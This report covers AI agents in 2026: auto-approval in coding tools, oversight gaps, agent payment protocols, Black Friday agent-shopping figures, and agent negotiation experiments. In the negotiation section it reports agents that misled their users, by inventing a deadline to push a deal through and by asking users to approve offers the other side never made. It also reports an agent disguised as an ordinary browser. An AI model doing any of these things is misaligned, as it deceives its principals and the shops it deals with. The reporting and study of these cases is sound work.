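In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In auto mode, an automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, and after repeated blocks Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Figures for automatic approval from before and after August are not comparable, because users previously had to turn it on themselves. Before the change, users had started 25% of interactive sessions in a looser mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic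 still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Among the surveyed developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who granted more autonomy compensated with closer review or additional safeguards. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions unread, compared with 43% of the others. The survey relies on self-reports and does not measure how often developers interrupt their agents, so it does not refute Anthropic's account of active monitoring. But it makes it harder to assume that monitoring replaces the scrutiny people give up.

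Experience may have more effect on how people check finished work. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of 9,427 agent-written code contributions on GitHub, found that a project's core developers were more likely than occasional contributors to ensure that accepted code had passed automated tests. But these tests examine the code, so they would not reveal that the agent had read a password file while writing it.

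Even a person who makes the final choice may be following the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. In a count of who made each decision, those choices could easily be attributed to the analysts, so people's 70% share of planning decisions may overstate their independent influence.

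### What a small share means at scale

In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

Even at 0.8%, a service that took a million actions a day would take 8,000 irreversible ones. Most would presumably be what somebody wanted, as a customer email usually is. But if one in a hundred were a mistake, the service would make 80 irreversible mistakes a day.

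The published shares are not enough to estimate how many irreversible actions happen with nobody involved. The number would be 27% of 8,000, or 2,160, if people were absent from these calls as often as from the rest. It would be lower if companies require approval specifically for irreversible actions, and higher if they have automated customer emails so that no one sees them.

The 73% figure is itself uncertain. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes detected a person who was not there. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, in a system the API records do not cover. Human involvement also varied with the task, from 87% of calls for the simplest work, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for the most complex, such as writing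 a compiler.

The riskiest groups of calls included handling patient records and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory. Agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7 out of 10 on independence but only 2.2 on risk. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real or simulated, and it believes many of the most alarming calls came from security tests.

Rating calls one at a time can also miss irreversible outcomes that many agents produce together, even when each action is reversible. In the bank run described earlier, every depositor's agent makes a transfer that its owner could reverse the next day, but by then the bank may have failed. A low share of irreversible actions is therefore reassuring only about individual mistakes.

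### Whether people hold agents back

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar arguments. All three have products to sell, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

Agents' longest turns grew smoothly as Anthropic released new models. If ability alone determined their length, each release should have produced a jump. The smooth growth suggests that users were gradually trusting models with work they could already do, though improvements to the product could have the same effect. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff intervened less as results improved, but this does not establish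 how much less they could have intervened.

The most striking comparison is also the least reliable, because its two figures measure different things. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced a way to rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half of the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's figure for the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a human would need, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. If an agent finished a five-hour job in 20 minutes, the job would count as five hours on METR's scale and 20 minutes on Anthropic's, so a gap would appear even though the user had delegated the whole job.

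METR also tests models without human help or real consequences, and people have good reason to supervise work that fails half the time. Anthropic says the two measures are not directly comparable. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR has since found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

Data from OpenAI allow a fairer comparison, because they also measure the tasks people delegate by how long they would take a person. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. People were clearly learning to ask for more. However, the figure includes tasks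 that Codex may not have completed, and models improved during the same months, so the trend does not show whether the gap was closing.

How much an agent can do on its own also depends on the work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* OpenAI's November figures on its internal research. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

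Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers reported granting agents varied more with the developer than with the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. If people matched autonomy to ability, it would vary much more between activities. Much of the remaining variation may reflect individual developers' choices about particular activities. Even so, the result suggests that Anthropic's claim is true of some people and wrong about others. A cautious developer may check work that an agent does reliably, while a trusting one may let it do work it often gets wrong.

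### When agents outnumber the people watching them

By autumn 2026, the length of a single run was becoming a less useful measure because people had begun to run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving vehicle company Nuro who usually opens three or four sessions and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

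AI companies let agents do the most on their own. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how people there still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August.

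These ratios make it harder to supervise agents as experienced users did in the February study, by approving actions automatically and interrupting when necessary. That approach depends on a person noticing that something is going wrong, and a person's attention does not grow with the number of agents. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools that make agents' work easier to follow. Records of what agents did could also help people catch problems afterwards, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

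## Shopping agents in the 2026 holiday season

Most of the evidence on how much people delegate to agents comes from programmers. In autumn 2026, Meta and OpenAI began to offer agents that run everyday errands for the general public and can spend their users' money. The sales from Black Friday (27 November) to Cyber Monday (30 November) were an early test of whether people would let agents buy things for them.

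### Muse and Dots

Meta introduced its agent, Muse, in September 2026. Muse shops much as a person would, by browsing a shop's website, putting goods in the basket, filling in the forms and paying. It is free to use, although agents cost more to run than chatbots. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that Meta is counting on transaction fees from Muse's purchases to offset the cost. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That figure counts everyone who signed up, whether or not they let Muse buy anything.

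OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they can start tasks unprompted. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to people paying $20 a month on 2 December. Most of OpenAI's subscribers therefore got Dots after the holiday weekend, so the Black Friday figures offer little evidence about Dots.

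### How an agent pays

When someone types a card number into a website, the shop and the bank generally assume that the card's owner is at the keyboard and wants the goods. Neither assumption is safe when an agent fills in the form. If the agent buys the wrong thing, both the shop and the owner need a way to show what the owner did and did not agree to.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard announced in September 2025, handles this with digitally signed records called mandates. The buyer's phone keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the contents of a record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the record has changed. The agent doesn't hold the private key, so it cannot sign for the buyer.

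Suppose the student from the earlier example has her agent buy a refurbished bicycle from a shop that supports AP2. In the protocol's original design, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent finds a bicycle for £170 and asks the shop for a basket.
2. The shop returns a list of the goods, the price and the delivery terms, and signs it. This commits the shop to the offer.
3. The student's phone shows her the basket on a screen that the agent does not control. She approves it, for example with her fingerprint, and the phone signs it. The result is a cart mandate.
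4. The service that holds her card details supplies a token to pay with, so the agent never needs the card number.
5. A payment mandate connects the payment to the approved basket. It also informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.
6. The shop's payment company requests the money. The bank can approve the charge, decline it or ask the student for another check, such as a one-time code.

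The cart mandate is the proof that she agreed. If the shop charges £270, the charge will not match the basket she signed.

The proof that a shopper authorised a purchase is weaker when she isn't there to approve the basket. She can sign an intent mandate in advance, authorising the agent to buy, for example, a sound commuter bicycle for no more than £200 before Saturday. Her signature covers this instruction, but the agent decides which bicycle satisfies it. A bank can easily check the price and date against the mandate, but not whether a bicycle with worn brakes is "sound", so a dispute would depend on what she meant by that word.

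A signature also doesn't show that the buyer read what she signed. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and shoppers who get frequent requests may do the same. AP2 can prove the consent that matters for a refund claim, but it can't ensure that buyers consider a purchase carefully before approving it.

Two related standards, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe and the Universal Commerce Protocol from Google, cover the checkout. They let an agent request a basket and place the order through a channel the shop provides, without using the shop's web pages. AP2 covers only permission and payment and can work alongside such a standard. The card company Mastercard announced at a 2026 trade show that it would join Google's new protocol and bring its own system, Agent Pay, to the checkout in Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

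Over the holiday weekend, most orders placed by agents did not go through a checkout protocol. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a company that screens online orders for fraud, shows that 80% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through shops' ordinary web pages and 20% through a protocol. In the week of 7 September, only 15% went through web pages. The change coincided with the arrival of Muse, which Forter first detected in the week of 21 September and which uses shops' web pages, as do the agents Grok and Instinct. This approach spread because an agent that can operate a browser can try any shop immediately, without waiting for the shop to adopt a protocol.

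When an agent shops for a user, the shop may receive little more than a completed form. Visa and the internet company Cloudflare offer ways for an agent to sign its requests to a website, which helps the shop recognise the agent. But a shop that recognises Muse still doesn't know what Muse's user asked for. Who pays for a mistake is already a practical question. In November, according to a TechCrunch report that Landymore cites, more banks were saying that customers who use AI agents must bear any losses themselves, even if they get hacked.

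### What the Black Friday figures count

Search Engine Journal's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026), by Slobodan Manic, reports that more than half of shoppers used AI, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Other companies published figures that seem to conflict with these, including a near doubling of AI traffic and a 197-fold increase in agents' orders. Most of the conflict arises because the figures count different things: people who consult AI, visits that AI sends to shops, sales that AI influences, and orders that an agent places.

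Many adults consult AI when they shop, which commits them to very little. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, which could be as small as asking a chatbot to compare two kettles. Only 23% trusted generative AI to handle a transaction. Most of those who had used AI were using what this report calls a chatbot, and they still decided what to buy and paid for it themselves.

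IBTimes' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports that the software company Adobe measured a 91% increase over 2025 in visits to American retailers' websites from AI services, and a 1,373% increase over 2024. These figures imply that AI traffic grew nearly eightfold between 2024 and 2025 and then almost doubled, so percentage growth has slowed sharply. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, measured a rise of 123%. The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) gives a Salesforce figure of 67% for the United States. The two Salesforce figures probably cover different places or dates.

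Adobe found that visitors sent by AI in the first quarter of 2026 were about 42% more likely to buy than other visitors, whereas a year earlier they had been 38% less likely. But when a person follows a chatbot's link and then pays, that counts as AI traffic, not as an agent's order.

The largest dollar figures are estimates of AI's influence on spending. Before the season, according to IBTimes, Salesforce projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion, or 21%, of the $357 billion it expected people to spend worldwide in the week around Black Friday. Such estimates can include any purchase in which AI played some part, such as by recommending a product on the shop's own site, and they don't show whether the shopper would have bought the same thing anyway.

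Orders placed by agents were far rarer. IBTimes puts them at less than 1% of transactions, which is consistent with one in 6,150 but much less precise. The best check comes from Stripe, whose digital wallet, Link, lets agents pay. Landymore, citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. If the total was no smaller in 2026, agents accounted for at most one dollar in every 2,000 that Stripe processed.

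The figures of one dollar in 2,000 and one order in 6,150 are closer than they look, because agents' orders are larger. On Forter's network, the average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. If that ratio held everywhere, one order in 6,150 would amount to about one dollar in 2,800. The remaining gap is small, given that the figures come from different groups of shops. At $218 each, Stripe's $20 million would be roughly 90,000 orders.

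The higher average includes travel, where agents' orders averaged $509 over the autumn, and a few very large purchases, so it doesn't show that agents make people spend more. Over the same period, 72% of agents' orders were for less than $200.

### How 197 times as many can still be very few

Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. Its page does not give the number of orders, but a rough calculation suggests that the starting point was very small. If agents also placed one order in 6,150 on Forter's network this year, and the total number of orders there grew by 19%, as the value of approved orders did, then last year's share would have been about one order in a million. From that base, almost any product that caught on at all would have produced a large multiple.

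Much of the increase also came from Muse, a product that did not exist a year earlier. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on the network in the week to 29 November, while Grok placed 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Without Muse's orders, the multiple would have been roughly 90. The effect of Muse's arrival is harder to estimate, because some of its users might otherwise have bought through another agent.

According to Stripe's figures in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026), spending through agents was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, with 71% more purchases and 49% more shoppers. One in three of those shoppers was using an agent to buy for the first time. People shop more on Black Friday by every method, so some of the increase is due to the day rather than to wider use of agents. The share of first-time buyers is better evidence of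 adoption, though it doesn't show how many will use an agent again.

Nearly every company that publishes these numbers would profit from more shopping through AI. Stripe earns money from payments and helped write a checkout protocol. Adobe and Salesforce sell software that retailers use to attract and serve online shoppers. Forter advises shops not to block agents along with other automated visitors, and offers a tool that checks whether a site is ready for them. These interests affect which numbers a company emphasizes more than whether the numbers are accurate. For example, a company can lead with "197 times" or with a share of all orders, and both may be correct.

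For the same reason, the small figures are more credible. Stripe had no commercial motive to understate the $20 million. The payment company Adyen offers tools for selling through AI platforms, according to PYMNTS's *Adyen Debuts Agentic Solutions for Enterprise Merchants* (2026). Yet when Adyen (2026) announced that it had processed a record $49 billion over the weekend, it credited surging volume and contactless checkouts in its headline, which did not mention agents.

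People in the industry disagree about the results. Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth in agents' orders "definitely disappointing", as Landymore reports. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, replied in effect that the technology was three months old and that its users seemed to be coming back. Both can be right, because Stempeck is comparing the results with what AI companies promised and Tedeschi is comparing them with the position in August. The consulting firm McKinsey projected in October 2025 that agents could handle up to $1 trillion of American consumer sales by 2030. The $20 million from one holiday weekend neither supports nor refutes that projection. Repeat purchases in an ordinary month would be a better guide, since they would show whether people keep using agents after the holiday sales end.

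The figures are also mostly American. In China, Alipay has reported more than 120 million transactions in one week through its AI payment service, which people can use to order food and drink inside Alibaba's Qwen chatbot. That count may include many orders that a person confirmed one at a time, so it isn't comparable with Forter's. Even so, adoption seems to depend on more than trust in the technology. Qwen's users can order and pay within one company's services, while an American agent often has to use the website of a shop that may not want it there.

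### Which shops let agents in

Retailers have set very different rules for shopping agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes four retailers' approaches. The television shopping company QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the fashion brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Walmart lets people choose its products in Google's Gemini assistant, and then its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own.

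Shops have reason to be wary of shopping agents. An agent that operates a browser looks much like the automated programs that criminals use to test stolen cards or buy up scarce goods, and Forter warns that fraud rings now use the same tools as shoppers. Blocking all automated visitors is the simplest defence, but it also turns away customers who sent an agent in good faith. Forter, which sells a service that judges the identity and intent behind each order, recommends that approach instead, and it would be fairer to those customers.

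In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Comet entered these accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. It argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to allow them. It also said Comet put customers' data at risk and gave them a worse shopping experience.

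Perplexity replied that an agent acts for the customer and should have the same access to the shop as the customer. It accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, because an agent that goes straight to the right product doesn't look at sponsored results.

Perplexity and Amazon disagree about whether a customer's permission is enough to let an AI agent into her Amazon account. Perplexity argues that if she may log in herself, she may send software to do it for her. Amazon replies that the account sits on its computers and that her consent cannot replace the company's. In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, because Perplexity's Comet had its users' permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts. An appeals court suspended the order within days. Neither ruling finally decided whether a customer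 can authorise an agent that the shop has refused.

The two sides' best points are compatible. Shops have to detect fraud and settle disputes, so they can reasonably require agents to identify themselves, which Visa's and Cloudflare's systems make possible. That need alone does not justify refusing every agent that identifies itself. Perplexity's argument supports giving agents access, but it does not give them a right to pose as people.

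### Who steers demand

Access matters to both shops and agent developers because whoever presents the options influences what people buy. On its own website, a shop decides which bicycles appear first, sells some of the best positions to advertisers and suggests a lock and a helmet before payment. An agent can read the same page, ignore the advertisements and show the user only one bicycle. The shop still makes the sale, but the agent's developer has more influence over which product the user buys.

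The four retailers' rules give agents different shares of this influence. QVC lets an agent handle everything up to the payment. Walmart gives up some control over how people discover its products but keeps control of the basket, where it can still suggest additions and deal with the customer directly. Amazon keeps both discovery and the basket on its own site, and in November 2025 it added automatic buying to its assistant, Rufus. Customers who want an agent to shop on Amazon therefore have to use one that Amazon controls, which is unlikely to send them to a cheaper shop.

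An independent agent may still be biased. Meta's fees give it a reason to want Muse's users to complete purchases, and if some shops paid higher fees than others, Meta would also have a reason to favour them. Even without such an incentive, an agent's habits could shift sales between sellers. Agents in simulated markets have tended to accept the first offer they receive, which would favour sellers who respond quickly over those with better offers. Muse and Grok place 72% of agents' orders on Forter's network, so a habit of either one would affect many sellers.

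So far, AI has changed where people look for products more than where they buy them. In PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026), 45% of consumers who shop with AI had bought from a retailer they had never tried before. But among those who now use AI for research they once did on Amazon, more than half still complete the purchase there. PYMNTS also found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were made on Amazon's own website. These survey results cannot show what people would have bought without AI, but they fit a pattern in which a shopper chooses a product with a chatbot's help and then buys it from a familiar retailer.

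This helps to explain how Amazon can afford to keep agents out. Agents place only one order in 6,150, so a shop that blocks them all loses almost no sales, as long as people who research with AI can still click through and buy for themselves. That would change if customers began to leave the whole purchase to an agent, because the agent would compare only the shops it could enter and the customer would not see the others.

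## A real marketplace where agents bargained for people

An agent that fills in a shop's checkout form pays the listed price. If the seller has an agent too, the price depends on how the two bargain, and one may be better at it than the other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) reports a test of this. In December 2025, the company set up a market where employees at its San Francisco office could trade their belongings, with Claude agents doing all the buying and selling.

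### How the market worked

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic paid them this amount afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. One employee, Rowan, asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent kept it up throughout.

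The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging service. Software chose agents at random, and a chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language, without a fixed protocol. Nobody approved deals or intervened once trading began. Anthropic says it does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants would exchange goods based on only one run, and they did not learn which until they had completed a survey. It was one of the all-Opus runs, so all of Project Deal's evidence about weaker agents comes from sales that nobody carried out.

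In the real run, more than 500 items were listed, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents also made some odd mistakes. One bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, and another invented details about moving house while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog.

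### What a stronger agent was worth

In one negotiation, Rowan's agent advertised for any kind of bicycle and announced that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent, running on Opus, asked $75 for a broken folding bicycle about ten years old. Rowan's agent, also on Opus, pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer in another run, the price was $38.

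That $27 gap is about ten times the average effect, which Anthropic estimated from 161 items that sold in at least two runs. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05, which is the more suitable comparison for an average effect. They are about a fifth of the median price of $12, which is lower than the mean because a few items were expensive.

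People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku, a large gap given that participants averaged between five and six deals each. This is the most certain of the results, with a p-value of 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. The price effects are less certain, with p-values of 0.030 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers. Based on a rough calculation from the p-value for sellers, the true advantage to a seller could be anywhere from about 25 cents to $5. Items offered by Opus were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

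One of the published comparisons exaggerates the effect of the model on price. Sales from an Opus seller to a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. But for the same item, having a Haiku buyer instead of an Opus buyer raised the price by only $2.45, so most of the $5.55 gap probably arose because the two groups of sales involved different goods. The same-item estimates may also be somewhat high, because agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

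The price advantage is also purely relative. Every extra dollar for a seller comes from a buyer, so if everyone in the office had upgraded to Opus, nobody would have had that advantage.

### A loss that is hard to see

For the survey, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs without revealing which model had produced them. Their answers hardly reflected the differences in price. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where either extreme meant the deal was unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. Satisfaction with individual deals was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run.

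Anthropic draws the "uncomfortable implication" that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is consistent with guessing, but also with three-quarters of people being able to recognise the better run. An average fairness rating near 4 could include lopsided deals that cancel out. People were also ranking everything their agents had bought and sold, so someone whose Haiku agent found a book she had wanted for years could sensibly prefer that run even if the agent overpaid by $2.

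The sums were also small. At the average rates, a participant who made five or six deals through the weaker agent would have lost about $14 to worse prices, plus the value of the missed deals.

In other ways, though, the participants could notice a loss more easily than ordinary customers, because they could compare four outcomes for the same goods. In a normal market, someone whose agent sells a broken folding bicycle for $38 never learns that another agent would have got $65, and has no list price to check against.

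Requiring the owner's approval might not help, because the owner relies on the agent's account of the negotiation. In a simulated negotiation in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent pressed its user to accept a deal by inventing a two-minute deadline and threatening to close it unless the user objected in time. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals, found that some agents asked their users to approve sums the other side had never offered. One model did this in 27% of cases, and the others in at most 7%.

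The same test also scored whether agents represented their users faithfully, separately from whether they reached a deal. The best language model succeeded in 75% of cases and the weakest in 6%, while a simple rule-based program succeeded in 92%. Closing a deal is therefore poor evidence that an agent served its user well, and Project Deal's 186 agreements are not enough to establish whether its agents did.

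### Whether it helps to tell an agent to bargain hard

Some of Anthropic's volunteers wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others gave instructions such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their goods were not significantly more likely to sell. The goods that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

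This does not show that instructions are useless. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and those who wanted hard bargaining may have differed in other ways, including in what they had to sell. The analysis also classified instructions only as aggressive or not.

Anthropic then ran a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and their agents traded for one they would like to read. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, as had happened with the man with two snowboards. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed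 with its owner's on 61% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%.

An agent's asking price may matter more than its tone. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use it to get better terms. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. The sale of a lab-grown ruby in Project Deal fits this pattern. Opus listed it at $60 and sold it for $65 after several agents bid, whereas Haiku listed it at $40 and sold it for $35.

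*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) found a much larger role for instructions. Participants wrote a full strategy for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and were paid more if their agents did well. Imas and colleagues report that the text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation in results, while the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Better models made "not much of a difference", which conflicts with Project Deal unless the phrase refers to upgrading both sides at once.

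Anthropic acknowledges the tension with this study. Effort may be part of the explanation, since a playbook written for one kind of sale and revised after trial runs gives an agent far more to work with than a remark in a ten-minute interview about many belongings.

Tone can also matter, at least for some models. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Across about 120,000 negotiations, agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often but claimed less value when they did. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they closed. A hard bargainer can therefore get better prices but make fewer sales, which would leave little overall benefit. A competition of that size can also detect effects that a market of 69 people would miss.

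### Whether other studies find the same inequality

Project Deal was a narrow test. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered. They were bargaining with Anthropic's $100 over things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and many would have been embarrassed to take advantage of a coworker. Both models came from Anthropic, which charges more for Opus than for Haiku and so benefits if customers believe that a stronger agent is worth the higher price. Studies with other companies' models test whether the result depends on these conditions, although their goods and buyers are simulated.

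An earlier simulation also found that weaker models got worse deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, using real retail prices. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one side. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, while weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. In Project Deal, buyers' and sellers' losses were nearly equal, so the larger penalty for sellers may depend on the models or the setting.

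Zhu and colleagues also found failures that would cost people more than a slightly worse price. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model at this task, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Some agents revealed their budgets, the seller's agent raised its price to match, and they paid more than the retail price. Rowan's agent took a similar risk when it advertised its $100 limit. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should make fewer of these errors.

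In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested whether the more capable agent wins. They ran 9,840 simulated negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer bargained over a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The main measure was how the two divided the surplus, the total gain from the trade. If a seller would accept as little as $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, the surplus is $60, and a price of $65 gives the seller $25 of it.

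When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did get the better deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the surplus when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, for an average profit of $931. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it kept only 48%, for an average profit of $680. GPT-5.2 earned more by holding out longer before agreeing.

Across companies, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it bargained. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to the other two companies' best models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Because these tests matched top models against one another, they show that similarly advanced models can bargain very differently, but not that a weak model from one company would beat a strong one from another.

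The largest influence on the split was an instruction from Liang and Xu telling both agents how much each side would lose from every extra round of talks. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when delay hurt the buyer more to about 67% when it hurt the seller more. That 40-point range is more than twice the effect of swapping the stronger and weaker models. It partly reflects the experiment's design, because each agent knew how much the other would lose by waiting, which a real seller would rarely disclose. Even so, it suggests that an owner may gain more by telling an agent there is no hurry than by telling it to bargain hard.

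Bargaining skill can also improve separately from general ability. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters, to sell three items to three possible buyers with a limited number of messages. Training raised its share of the available surplus from 19% to 34%. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 captured 20%, and Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, about 25%. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and its results, except among Google's Gemini models.

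These studies support Project Deal's main finding that unequal agents can produce unequal prices, but they weaken the advice to buy the most advanced model. A retailer that trains a small model on thousands of its own sales could out-bargain a customer who pays for the best general assistant. The customer would have even less reason to suspect she was at a disadvantage, since her agent would outperform the retailer's on almost any other task.

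This complicates the two remedies described in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which are giving everyone access to a basic agent and issuing credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar capability. A credential based on general ability would not separate the retailer's specialist from a weak model. A useful credential would have to measure bargaining itself, in the role the agent will play and against a range of opponents. Giving everyone a basic agent would be simpler and would prevent some of the worst outcomes. In Liang and Xu's tests, 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models. But a mid-range agent can still do badly against a stronger one, as GPT-5-mini did against GPT-5.2.

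## Simulated markets with many agents

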